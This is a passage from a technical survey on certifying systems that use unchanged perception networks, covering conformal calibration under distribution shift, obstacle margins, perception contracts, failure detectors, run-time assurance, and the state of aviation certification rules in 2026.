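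An operator who can't predict how the context will change may still be willing to assume a limit on how much. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, showed how to enlarge conformal predictions so that they remain almost exactly valid for every distribution within a chosen divergence of the calibration data. For total variation, the correction is simple. According to *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), coverage of β on the old distribution guarantees coverage of at least max(0, β − Δ) on the new one. To keep the miss rate below ε, the operator therefore calibrates the monitor for ε − Δ, which requires

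M > 1/(ε − Δ) − 1.

| Assumed limit on the shift (Δ) | Faults needed for a 10% miss rate | Faults needed for a 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 percentage points | 12 | 33 |
| 4 percentage points | 16 | 100 |
| 6 percentage points | 25 | No number is enough |
| 9 percentage points | 100 | No number is enough |

If no number of faults is enough, only an alarm that always sounds meets the target. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms on every trip, including those in the old context.

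Choosing Δ is the hardest part. Cauchois and colleagues estimate the likely future shift from data, but for an airport this would take many faults from several contexts. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, acknowledge that engineers often don't know the limit exactly, and treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious. This is reasonable engineering, but the resulting certificate guarantees a 5% miss rate only if the shift is at most 4 percentage points, which nobody has established.

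Total variation also doesn't account for how far the scores move. A slightly cleaner lens might lower every anomaly score by 0.01, which could give a large distance if the scores lie close together, even though lowering the threshold by 0.01 would fix the problem. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that separates small changes to every score from large changes to a few. The taxiing operator could then calibrate for ε − Δ and lower the threshold by the largest of the small changes it expects.

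The operator can also avoid correcting for the same shift twice. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) separates changes in the inputs from changes in how outcomes depend on them, whereas the method of Cauchois and colleagues guards against the worst combination of both. At the new airport, the operator could use weights to account for the known increase in fog and keep Δ for unknown differences in how fog affects the scores.

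There is still little evidence from control systems. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, calibrated a safety shield for a simulated F-16's throttle in normal conditions and then tested it with sensor noise, delays and an altered aerodynamic model. In the hardest scenario, the aircraft held its airspeed within limits in 95% of runs with the shield, 75% with a simple limit on throttle changes and 60% with neither. But each figure comes from 20 runs, and chance could easily explain the difference between 19 successes and 15. Enlarging the calibrated threshold was also optional in their procedure, so the result is weak evidence about the worst-case correction itself.

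### Adjusting the threshold in service

Another approach makes no assumption about the shift and corrects the threshold as errors occur. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced the rule, which for the monitor would be

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − missₜ).

Here t counts faults, εₜ is the miss rate the monitor is currently calibrated for, ε is the target miss rate, and γ is the step size. The term missₜ is 1 if the monitor missed fault t and 0 if it caught it.

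With ε and γ both at 0.05, one miss lowers the working rate from 5% to 0.25%, and 19 caught faults then raise it back to 5%. If the alarm always sounds when the working rate is zero or less, the monitor misses at most 0.05T + 2 of the first T faults. This bound holds however the weather changes, because it follows only from the arithmetic of the updates.

The rule requires feedback on whether the monitor missed each fault. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) speeds up the adaptation but relies on the same feedback. A car predicting a pedestrian's path gets this feedback automatically, since it sees a few seconds later where the pedestrian went. But if an alarm stops an aircraft before any fault occurs, nobody learns whether one would have followed. A missed fault also goes unnoticed if the aircraft stays on the runway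 by luck. Instruments that record the true state would provide the feedback, but a trip with them is another calibration run.

The rule can even lock the aircraft in place. After one miss the working rate is 0.25%, far below 1/34, the lowest rate a monitor with 33 fault scores can achieve, so the alarm has to sound at every step. The aircraft then never leaves its stand, so it has no more faults and the working rate doesn't change.

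The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so it doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch a particular fault before it causes an accident. A device that ignored the camera and sounded at random for 95% of faults would meet the same target. A good record also loosens the monitor's threshold. In the example, 100 caught faults in a row raise the working rate from 5% to 30%, so the monitor could then miss several faults in the first foggy week. Rahaman and colleagues reject adaptive methods because an average over time doesn't ensure safety at each moment.

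*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds over shorter periods, but they weaken as the distribution changes faster. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate let the threshold settle at the right value when the distribution stays the same. However, small steps slow the threshold's response when the distribution changes.

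### Calibrating with deliberate variations

Engineers can also prepare for a shift by creating one before deployment. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SAFECAST* with robot arms controlled by frozen vision-language-action policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. An earlier detector called SAFE passes a policy's internal values at each step to a small network, which estimates the risk that the attempt will fail. SAFECAST keeps this design but adds varied attempts to the data used to train the small network and to the data used to set its threshold. The researchers created these attempts by placing distracting objects in the scene, rewording the instruction or doing both, then having the policy repeat the task.

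The experiments used two policies in simulation and two on a real Franka arm, where the tests included unfamiliar objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. The calibration data for π₀, one of the policies run on the real arm, consisted of 42 ordinary attempts and 30 varied ones. The table gives two measures of performance, both averaged over many thresholds. The area under the curve shows how well the detector separates failures from successes. It covers only part of the range of thresholds, so a value below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean the detector is worse than guessing. The F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

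| Policy and setting | Area, SAFE | Area, SAFECAST | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | F1, always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulated | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π₀, real arm | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π₀-FAST, real arm | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every row, although the gain in area for OpenVLA was not statistically significant after correction for 12 tests. However, on the real arm with π₀ (third row), a detector that always predicted failure would have had a higher F1 score than either method, though it would have stopped every attempt.

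Training the small network in simulation and calibrating it on varied real attempts worked better than using real data for both, with an area of 0.41 compared with 0.23. The detector generally did worse when the researchers also varied lighting, table texture and other features than when they used only distracting objects and reworded instructions.

SAFECAST sets its thresholds from successful attempts, so it controls false alarms but doesn't bound missed failures. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that it doesn't restore the formal guarantee under an arbitrary shift. For the taxiing aircraft, a threshold based on 20 faults of each kind does bound missed failures, however often each kind occurs. Neither method covers a kind of fault that nobody thought to include.

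### Noticing that the context has changed

Nobody measures the perception error in service, so a test for a changed context has to use what the operator can observe on ordinary trips, such as the weather. Suppose that 10% of the calibration runs had fog. To test whether fog has become more common, the operator can keep a running score that starts at 1, doubles after each foggy trip and is multiplied by 8/9 after each trip without fog. If fog still affects 10% of trips, the expected score stays at 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The operator can therefore check the score after every trip and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, without the repeated checks pushing the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

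If fog now affects 20% of trips, the score takes about 70 trips to reach 20. If fog affects 15%, the score takes about 245 trips, even with bets chosen for that change. At ten trips a day, that is one week and three and a half weeks. Because trips on the same day share their weather, an operator might count only one trip per day. It would then take more than two months to notice that fog had doubled, and the season might be over by then.

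Such a test can limit the number of trips made with an outdated threshold, but it can't warn of a sudden change in advance. The old guarantee lapses on the first trip in the new context, before the test has any data from that context.

A gradual change gives the test more time to detect it if the operator has reserved some room for a shift. Even then, the reserve may run out before the test detects the change. Clear trips have no faults, so a small change in the weather can greatly change the mix of faults. Suppose that 10% of trips have fog, 20% have rain, and all of these trips have a fault. Fog then accounts for 33% of faults, or 43% if it spreads to 15% of trips. The test needs about 245 trips to detect this change, and by then the change has already used up a reserve of almost ten percentage points.

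Testing the anomaly scores instead of the weather would catch changes that nobody had listed, but it would also flag harmless ones. Fresh paint on the runway might raise every score without making the estimates worse. A misleading marking that resembled the autoencoder's training images would cause faults but barely change the scores.

The operator gets an earlier warning by measuring the conditions directly. Rahaman and colleagues assume that a robot can observe a quantity such as traffic density or visibility while it operates. A generative model then produces synthetic calibration data for the observed value, and the planner adds a margin for the difference between the synthetic and real data. In a crowd simulator, this planner had fewer safety violations than one that used fixed calibration data. As with the other worst-case methods, someone has to supply a limit on that difference between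 synthetic and real data.

A simpler version for the taxiing aircraft would be to measure visibility before each trip and refuse to start in conditions that the calibration runs didn't cover. The operator would also have to drop any calibration runs that this rule would have refused, so that the remaining runs represent the trips it allows. Unlike a test on past trips, this check happens before the aircraft moves. But it works only for conditions that the operator measures, so a visibility gauge beside the runway won't detect a scratch on the aircraft's camera lens.

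## Other ways to certify a system around an unchanged network

Other researchers protect a system with an unchanged perception network by methods other than a calibrated alarm and a fallback plan. For example, they add a safety margin around every obstacle the network detects, or use a mathematical bound on the network's errors.

### A calibrated margin around every obstacle

Dixit and colleagues tested their method, Perceive with Confidence, on a four-legged robot that finds obstacles with 3DETR, a pre-trained network that draws boxes around objects in a depth camera's data. The boxes are often too small or slightly out of place. The method enlarges every box by the same margin on every side instead of using an alarm, and the robot's planner treats the enlarged boxes as solid.

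To calibrate the margin, they give each room a single score:

U = the smallest margin with which the boxes cover every visible obstacle, from every position in the room.

If a chair's box falls 10 centimetres short from most positions but 80 centimetres short from one angle, the room's score is at least 80 centimetres. The researchers simulated 400 rooms, each 8 metres square with one to five chairs, and checked 2,000 robot positions in each. Hundreds of thousands of views produced only 400 scores, one per room, just as a taxiing run produces at most one fault score.

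They wanted the boxes to be right in at least 85% of new rooms. Under the Beta calculation for a single calibration set, they needed a margin that was too small for only about 43 of the 400 rooms, rather than 60 (15%), to be 99% confident of this. The resulting margin was 0.75 metres in simulation and 0.73 metres for the real robot.

This margin is large for a room full of chairs, since two chairs have to stand about 1.5 metres apart before the robot sees any free space between them. But the robot has to accept the full margin only in its first view. As it moves, it keeps a spot marked as occupied only if every view so far has marked it, so the excess soon disappears.

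This shortcut works only if every view is right, because one view that misses part of a chair permanently marks that part as free space. If each view were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, ten views would all be right only about 60% of the time. The score therefore uses the worst position in the room, not the average one. Using the worst position also lets the operator change the planner without recalibrating, as long as the robot stays among positions like those in the sample.

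The researchers compared their method with one that calibrates for the average error over all positions and produced a margin of only 5 centimetres. In 100 new simulated rooms, that method mistook part of an obstacle for free space more than 65% of the time, as did the uncalibrated detector and a detector fine-tuned on similar rooms but not calibrated. Many of these mistakes were harmless because the chair was not in the robot's way.

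They were less harmless in a second simulation, in which a chair always stood between the robot and its goal.

| Method | Collisions in 100 rooms | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated detector | 34 | 66 |
| Calibrated for the average position | 29 | 71 |
| Calibrated for the worst position | 4 | 66 |

The robot with the large margin reached its goal as often as the uncalibrated one. In the other 30 rooms it ran out of time but didn't hit anything.

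The difference was greater on the real robot, which was tested in 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs. The method based on the average error gave it a margin of 0.02 metres, and it misjudged an obstacle in every arrangement and hit a chair in half of them. With the 0.73-metre margin, it was safe in 27 arrangements.

Fine-tuning the detector before calibrating it reduced the simulated margin to about 0.65 metres. The robot could then find a path between chairs 1.3 metres apart instead of 1.5, a useful but modest improvement.

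The guarantee assumes that the obstacles don't move and that the robot knows its own position. In the hardware trials, the position came partly from the same camera as the obstacle boxes, so if the camera had been blinded, the robot would have lost both. A margin also can't help if the detector reports nothing, because there is no box to enlarge.

This approach fails for the taxiing aircraft if its errors in bad weather are too large. If rain or snow causes an error of 7 metres in 30% of runs, for example, a margin that holds in 95% of runs must be at least 7 metres, but the aircraft has only 6 metres between the centreline and its limit. A fixed margin suits a network that is somewhat wrong in most rooms. An alarm suits the aircraft's network better because its errors are small on most days and large on the rest.

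### Controllers that use a learned error bound

A fixed margin does not vary with location, although a network usually makes smaller errors near where its training images came from. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, use this difference to keep a vehicle where its network is reliable. They assume that the vehicle's dynamics are linear and known, and that the error depends only on the vehicle's state and changes gradually with it.

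Let R₀ be the largest error at the training states, and let S be the most that the error can grow for each metre between the vehicle and the nearest training state. At a distance D from that state,

error ≤ R₀ + S × D.

The error also affects D, because the controller steers by the wrong estimate. Let D₀ be how far the vehicle would stray from the training states with perfect perception, and Φ how many metres further it can stray for each metre of error. Then

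D ≤ D₀ + Φ × error.

The argument looks circular, because the error stays small only if the vehicle stays close, and the vehicle stays close only if the error is small. Substituting one inequality into the other resolves this, as long as SΦ is less than 1:

D ≤ (D₀ + ΦR₀) / (1 − SΦ).

For example, let R₀ = 0.2 metres, D₀ = 0.5 metres, S = 0.25 and Φ = 2. If the limit S holds out to 1.8 metres from the training states, the vehicle stays within that distance and the error stays below 0.65 metres. If S were 0.5 instead, SΦ would equal 1, and the formula would give no bound. Errors could then push the vehicle into places where the network makes larger errors, which push it further still. Engineers can reduce Φ by making the controller respond less strongly to the camera, but the vehicle then follows its route less closely.

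Dean and colleagues tried this in the CARLA driving simulator with a network trained on about 30,000 images from around one route. Over 200 runs, the controllers designed with this condition kept the vehicle close to the training data, while standard controllers let it drift away until perception and control failed together. The vehicle moved like a point mass, so the experiment tested the vision better than the driving.

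The same kind of bound can go into a safety filter. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, start from a *control barrier function* h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. An ordinary filter with perfect knowledge of the state x allows only commands u that satisfy

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

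where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the edge quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer, and at the edge h may not fall any further.

When the filter has only an estimate x̂, with an error of at most ε, it applies a stricter condition:

ḣ(x̂, u) − ε(a + b‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

The constants a and b measure how quickly the terms in the ordinary condition can change with the state. The term b‖u‖ makes the condition harder to satisfy with strong commands, because an error in the state estimate can change a strong command's effect more than a weak one's. If ε is too large, there may be no command that satisfies the condition.

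The researchers tested the filter on a simulated Segway. A network-like regression model, trained on 800 examples, estimated the Segway's tilt from camera images. The Segway left its safe region with an ordinary filter but stayed inside with the stricter one. However, the largest error in the successful run was 0.201, and the researchers had set ε to 0.2, so strictly speaking the guarantee didn't apply, even with a fixed camera and controlled lighting.

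The main difficulty is finding a reliable ε. It has to hold at every state, whereas machine learning researchers usually measure average error. Dean and colleagues show that the training examples must lie densely throughout the safe region, and most densely where the filter can tolerate the least error. Dean and Recht (2020) point out in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 20 values along each dimension, a grid over distance and heading has 400 points, but a grid over six state variables has 64 million.

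### Why a change of weather breaks the bound

These error bounds hold only if the same state keeps producing nearly the same image. The barrier-function paper explicitly assumes that the state and the measurement fully determine each other.

The assumption fails in rain, and driving more carefully can't fix this. Suppose one training image shows the runway from the centreline in sunshine, and the network's error on it is 0.2 metres. The aircraft later returns to exactly the same place in the rain, and the error is 7 metres. Its distance D from the training state is zero, so the formula still gives a bound of 0.2 metres.

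Engineers could treat the weather as part of the state, but this would add many dimensions, and they would need training images covering every kind and severity of weather. They would also have to describe the weather with numbers chosen so that the error changes gradually as the numbers change. Even a perfect bound on the error would not be enough, because no controller could tolerate the errors that heavy rain causes. The 2019 theory does extend to disturbances that have a bounded effect on the network's output, such as random pixel noise, but the bound is useful only if it is small.

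### Perception contracts

One approach is to prove safety only for stated conditions. A *perception contract* gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of estimates that the network may produce. *Conformance* requires the network's estimate to lie in M(x) in every state and condition covered. *Correctness* requires the system to stay safe whenever its estimates lie in those sets. If both hold, the whole system is safe in those conditions, and nobody has to analyse the network's internals.

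In the fallback design's terms, M(x) is an error set that can vary from place to place. A larger M(x) makes conformance easier but correctness harder.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that searches for conditions in which both requirements hold. The method learns a contract from sample images and computes everywhere the aircraft could go if its estimates lay anywhere in the sets. If the aircraft could leave the safe corridor, the method divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions with large errors and tries again.

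They applied it to a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land from 2.3 kilometres away, varying the strength of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. After 12 rounds, the method had found a set of conditions in which the computed path stayed within the corridor. An engineer would have been unlikely to guess the shape of this set, because at certain angles the sun made the runway too bright for the network when the ambient light was good, but helped when the ambient light was poor.

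All 30 test landings in the accepted conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 in the rejected conditions broke the safety requirement. In a second study, a drone flew through a series of gates in varying fog and light. It succeeded in all 20 runs in the accepted conditions and failed in 19 of 20 outside them. The method is therefore quite good at identifying, before a flight, the conditions in which an operator should not fly.

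The proof is conditional on the perception estimates staying inside the contract, and some did not. The contract contained 92.4% of the sampled landing estimates. It contained 98.6% of those from the 30 test landings, leaving about 410 of 30,000 outside, or roughly 14 per landing on average. One landing also left the computed region. Thirty safe landings are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees make sense only if the distribution of conditions stays the same in service.

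Two later proposals address the gap between the proof and the real setting. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) verifies a model of the system, then validates the result in the deployment environment, and attaches a probability to each step. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a generative model that produces images for each state under varying light and weather. The verification covers every condition in the modelled set, but it applies to real sleet only if the model can generate images that affect the network as real sleet does.

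### Using a contract while driving

A contract starts from the true state, which is unknown while the vehicle is driving. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) instead maps each estimate to its possible error, so that the controller can allow for it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) takes a similar approach for a simulated car that has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. A second network takes the perception system's estimate and produces a set of states that the car might be in. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these were true. For example, if the car ahead could be anywhere from 12 to 20 metres away, the controller brakes as if it were 12 metres away.

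They trained the second network on about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states from 20 weather settings. They then tested 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers. With the uncorrected estimates, the car was safe in all nine clear-weather scenarios and unsafe in all 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the trips by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state lay outside the computed set at some point, so the contract did not hold.

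How well the correction worked depended heavily on the controller. It worked in all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one controller but in only 6 with another, although all three controllers had been safe with perfect perception. An operator who changes the controller would therefore have to repeat the tests.

This method handles bad weather better than the bounds that depend on the state alone, because its training data include bad weather. Unlike an emergency stop, it also lets the car keep driving. But the set of possible states is based on the estimate, which contains little information when the detector detects no car in thick fog. To be safe, the set would have to include another car directly ahead after every such reading, so the car would have to brake even on an empty road.

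### A detector trained on failures of the whole system

Most of these methods assess how wrong the estimate can be. Chakraborty and colleagues instead examine where their simulated taxiing aircraft will end up if the network keeps steering. The two approaches can give different results, because even small errors sometimes build up until the aircraft leaves the runway.

For a starting state x, they define

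V(x) = the smallest signed distance to the edge of the runway that the aircraft reaches within ten seconds.

The distance is negative once the aircraft is off the runway, so a start x with V(x) ≤ 0 leads to failure. Control engineers call the set of all such starts a *backward reachable tube*. Simulating a million starts one at a time would have taken about 70 days, so the researchers recorded the network's commands at about a million states and trained another neural network to approximate V, for several times of day and two cloud conditions.

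They used the result to label camera images as safe or dangerous, then trained the detector on 240,000 of these images, taken from three runways in the morning and at night. They set its threshold by conformal calibration to catch 99.5% of dangerous images, then tested it on evening images from the same runways and from two runways that were not in its training data.

| Unseen runway, clear evening | Dangerous images caught | All images classified correctly |
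|---|---|---|
| Newark, original threshold | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| Newark, recalibrated | 98.7% | 84.8% |
| San Francisco, original threshold | 99.9% | 72.3% |
| San Francisco, recalibrated | 99.9% | 67.0% |

At Newark, the detector missed almost four times as many dangerous images as its target allowed. The original calibration data didn't include that runway or time of day, so the guarantee didn't apply. At San Francisco, it missed almost nothing but misclassified more than a quarter of all images, and nearly all of these errors were false alarms. Recalibrating with test images raised the average over all five runways to 99.5% but caused more false alarms.

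The detector also failed to recognise danger from yellow lines on one test runway, because none of the training runways had them. Its labels are still better suited to the task than the alternatives the researchers tried. One alternative was to compare estimates from five versions of the steering network, but these sometimes agreed on a wrong estimate and sometimes disagreed when the aircraft was in no danger.

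After an alarm, the aircraft can switch to satellite positioning, which in the simulation had typical random errors of about 1 metre and 1 degree. Switching greatly reduced the number of dangerous starts. It is a better fallback than stopping if the satellite signal is reliable, but the fallback-safe design is for machines without such a second source.

The other fallback lowers the speed by 0.01 metres per second for every image that the detector flags. The complete system ran at 25 images a second, so an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second would take 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop, compared with 12.5 metres under the braking plan considered earlier. The controller also doesn't check that there is room to slow down, so the aircraft may already be too close to the edge when the detector raises an alarm.

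Slowing down reduced the share of dangerous starting states by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%. These are percentages of possible starting states, not of trips, and they include states so close to the edge that hardly any controller could recover. If the comparison used the same ten-second horizon as the original analysis, it may also overstate the fallback's benefit, because an aircraft that slows gradually would still be moving at 2.5 metres per second when the calculation ended.

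### What targeted retraining achieved

The researchers also used the failures to retrain the steering network. They added dangerous images from one runway, labeled with the correct distances and headings, to the original training data, and repeated these images so that they would have enough influence. One round of retraining reduced the dangerous starts by 20%, about half as much as the detector and slowing did. It also reduced the estimation error by 10% on 125 random trajectories at Atlanta, which supplied none of the new images.

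The two percentages measure different kinds of improvement, because the retrained aircraft still taxis at full speed, while the other becomes safer by slowing down and perhaps not finishing the trip. Further rounds of retraining might improve safety more, and an engineer could use both methods together.

But the retrained network got worse in some states at Atlanta, even though its average error fell. The aircraft still left the runway there when the network encountered features missing from the new training images, such as another runway joining from the side. Retraining also required the original data, the training settings and a network the researchers could modify, and a company that buys a finished perception system may have none of these.

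### Choosing between the approaches

| Approach | What must be known | Data needed | What it guarantees | If perception fails completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback plan with a calibrated alarm | Motion model, exact fallback measurement and a recovery set | Runs with real faults in the new context, at least 20 for an average miss rate of 5% | A probability that a whole run is safe | The system carries out the fallback plan unless the alarm misses |
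| Calibrated margin | The robot's position and motion, and that obstacles stay still | Hundreds of rooms with known obstacle positions | A probability that a new room is free of collisions | No protection in that room; frequent failures make the margin unusable |
| Learned error bound | Motion model and a fixed relation between state and image | Dense labelled images throughout the safe region | Safety as long as the bound holds | The guarantee no longer applies |
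| Perception contract | Motion model and the conditions to be covered | Tens of thousands of labelled images in those conditions | Safety in those conditions if every estimate conforms | The proof excludes such conditions |
| Detector trained on system failures | Motion model and a realistic simulator | About a million simulated states and hundreds of thousands of images | A share of dangerous images caught | The system slows or changes sensors if the detector recognises the failure |
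| Retraining alone | The original data and training method | Labelled examples of the failures | Nothing without separate testing | No protection |

For a warehouse robot among shelves and chairs, the calibrated margin is probably the best choice. The lighting is steady, the detector's mistakes are moderate, and the robot can usually go around an obstacle that looks larger than it is. The margin doesn't require a recovery plan for when the robot can't see, although having one makes sense if the robot can simply stand still.

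Learned error bounds suit a narrower set of machines, such as a camera-guided machine that has only two or three state variables and works in a closed factory hall with fixed lamps. Engineers can photograph the whole working area, and the bound can hold at every moment, not just in most runs.

A perception contract is most useful when the operator can measure the conditions and refuse to start. Before a camera-guided approach, a pilot could check whether the light and the sun's angle are within the accepted set. The contract provides no fallback if the light changes during the descent, so the aircraft would still need a monitor and a plan for going around.

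Reachability analysis is useful during design even if nobody uses its detector in service. It revealed the misleading runway marking, which an engineer could then include in the calibration runs. Its detector is also a good candidate for the anomaly score in the fallback design, since it could prevent many of the unnecessary stops caused by harmless perception faults. The operator would still calibrate the detector's threshold with one score per run.

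The fallback plan with a calibrated alarm is the strongest choice when perception can fail completely and the machine has a safe state it can reach without perception. Its main weakness is that it needs real faults from the new context. The margin also needs new calibration data, but every room supplies a score, even if the detector works well there.

Retraining is the better choice when the same kind of failure happens often and engineers can collect labelled examples of it. An aircraft that stops on every wet day may be certifiably safe, but it is not very useful where it rains often. Retraining may also be the only choice for a car in the middle lane of a motorway, because it has no recovery set. Experience at Atlanta suggests that after retraining, engineers should search the new network for failures as thoroughly as they searched the old one.

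## What regulators require beyond a statistical guarantee

Sinha and colleagues certify their taxiing aircraft by proving a theorem that bounds the probability of an unsafe run if its assumptions hold. It assumes, for example, that the wheel encoders read correctly, that the software has no bugs and that later trips resemble the calibration runs. For an aviation authority, certifying an aircraft means approving it for use, and the authority first wants evidence that such assumptions hold.

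Developers usually present this evidence in a *safety case*, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence held together by a structured argument. The developers work out how each component could contribute to a hazard and set safety requirements for it, and independent testers check whether the learned components meet those requirements. The safety case needs approval before deployment. Afterwards, the operator has to keep it up to date and log any event that would invalidate it. A conformal bound could support the safety case's claim that the alarm is seldom late, but it provides no evidence about the encoders or the brakes.

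### A trusted wrapper around an untrusted function

Aviation has a standard for guarding software that engineers can't fully verify. ASTM International's *ASTM F3269-21* (2021) describes *run-time assurance*, in which a safety monitor watches a "complex function" or its effect on the aircraft. If the function misbehaves or drives the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function. This is the Simplex architecture, and the standard gives applicants a version they can cite to an authority. They may use it instead of, or in addition to, the usual proof that the software was correct before take-off.

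The burden of proof then moves to the components around the complex function. Aviation grades components by the worst effect of their failure, from level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). ASTM International requires every part of the run-time assurance system to meet the level that a safety assessment assigns to it. According to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), the monitor, the switch and the backup need a higher level than the function they guard, and the monitor needs trustworthy inputs.

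The 2023 taxiing design has the right parts, but regulators would not accept all of them. Its monitor relies on an autoencoder, so one neural network monitors another. Ferreira and colleagues note that safety monitors are normally simple because simplicity makes them reliable. But the conformal bound holds for any score, so the applicant would only have to show that the aircraft's software computes the same score as it did during calibration and compares it correctly with the threshold, not that the autoencoder had learned well.

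The camera is a bigger problem because it supplies both the network and the monitor. Suppose a software bug freezes the picture on a clear view of the runway. The network keeps reporting the same position, and the autoencoder reconstructs the image well, so the alarm stays silent while the aircraft rolls off the runway. A simple check that each image is new would catch this bug. More generally, any program that processes the image before it reaches the monitor, including the one that shrinks it and converts it to greyscale, needs the same assurance level as the monitor.

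The planner has a similar weakness, because the 2023 controller computes the task plan and the fallback plan in one optimisation, and a single bug could corrupt both. ASTM's recovery function is separate from the complex function. Engineers could treat the optimiser as untrusted and add a small verified program that checks each fallback plan and stores the last one that passed. For a linear system, the program would check a list of inequalities. The taxiing aircraft's plans are harder to check, because the controller tests them only on random samples.

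### What the aviation authorities accept in late 2026

The European and American regulators have no general rules in force for machine learning in aircraft, and neither is ready to allow it in the most critical roles. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept learned components only at level C or below, and only if they learned offline from labelled examples. An unchanged perception network meets the second condition.

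EASA is working on both rules and guidance. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would add them to the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance that for the first time explores "advanced automation", in which a human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). This would include an aircraft that taxied with nobody on board. The consultation on this guidance closed in August, and the guidance was still a proposal in September.

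The draft industry standard has similar limits. SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, are writing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. The seventh draft, as presented in their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only models that no longer learn in service. Applicants can't use the standard if the hazard assessment calls for a level above C. The two bodies were aiming to publish in June 2026, but *GURU* (2026), a November paper on automating safety-critical engineering, still describes the standard as in development.

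The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works project by project. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, starts with low-risk uses and separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after approval, from "learning" systems, which can continue to change. The FAA has agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network complies with the rules. The network recommends cruising altitudes, which the pilot can accept or reject, and its function requires only a low level of assurance (level D). Collins still had to document the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA did not relax its requirements even though the network is a small part of a larger system.

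The FAA also worries that the draft standard focuses on how developers build a model rather than how the finished model performs. The agency wants applicants to state the model's expected error with a statistical level of confidence. Conformal calibration fits this request quite well because it tests the finished system. EASA is exploring runtime monitors as one way to show compliance.

Whether the taxiing aircraft can use a learned monitor depends on how severe leaving the runway is judged to be in the safety assessment. If it is classified as a major failure, the monitor needs level C, and a learned monitor might qualify. If it is classified as hazardous, the monitor needs level B, which rules out the autoencoder for now. Engineers could replace the autoencoder with a score from conventional software, such as a measure of image contrast, and calibrate it in the same way, although they might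 get more false alarms.

The applicant also can't assume that a good monitor lowers the level required of the perception network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction merely because a learned component sits inside a larger system. Run-time assurance is used largely to obtain such a reduction, so the applicant would have to settle early with EASA whether a monitor can justify one.

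### An operating domain is not a deployment context

Regulators use an *operational design domain* to describe where a system may work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes EASA's definition, which covers the conditions a learned component was designed for, such as the weather, the place or the time of day. The domain sets limits on these conditions but, unlike a deployment context, doesn't specify how often each occurs. For example, "daylight, with visibility above one kilometre" is the same domain whether fog comes once a week or once a year.

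An average over a context can hide rare conditions. EASA wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into boxes and checking the data in each. The taxiing simulations had seven kinds of disturbance at five severities, which makes 35 boxes. If all 35 were equally likely, the 33 or so disturbed runs in the calibration set would leave about 13 boxes empty, and most of the others would hold only one or two runs.

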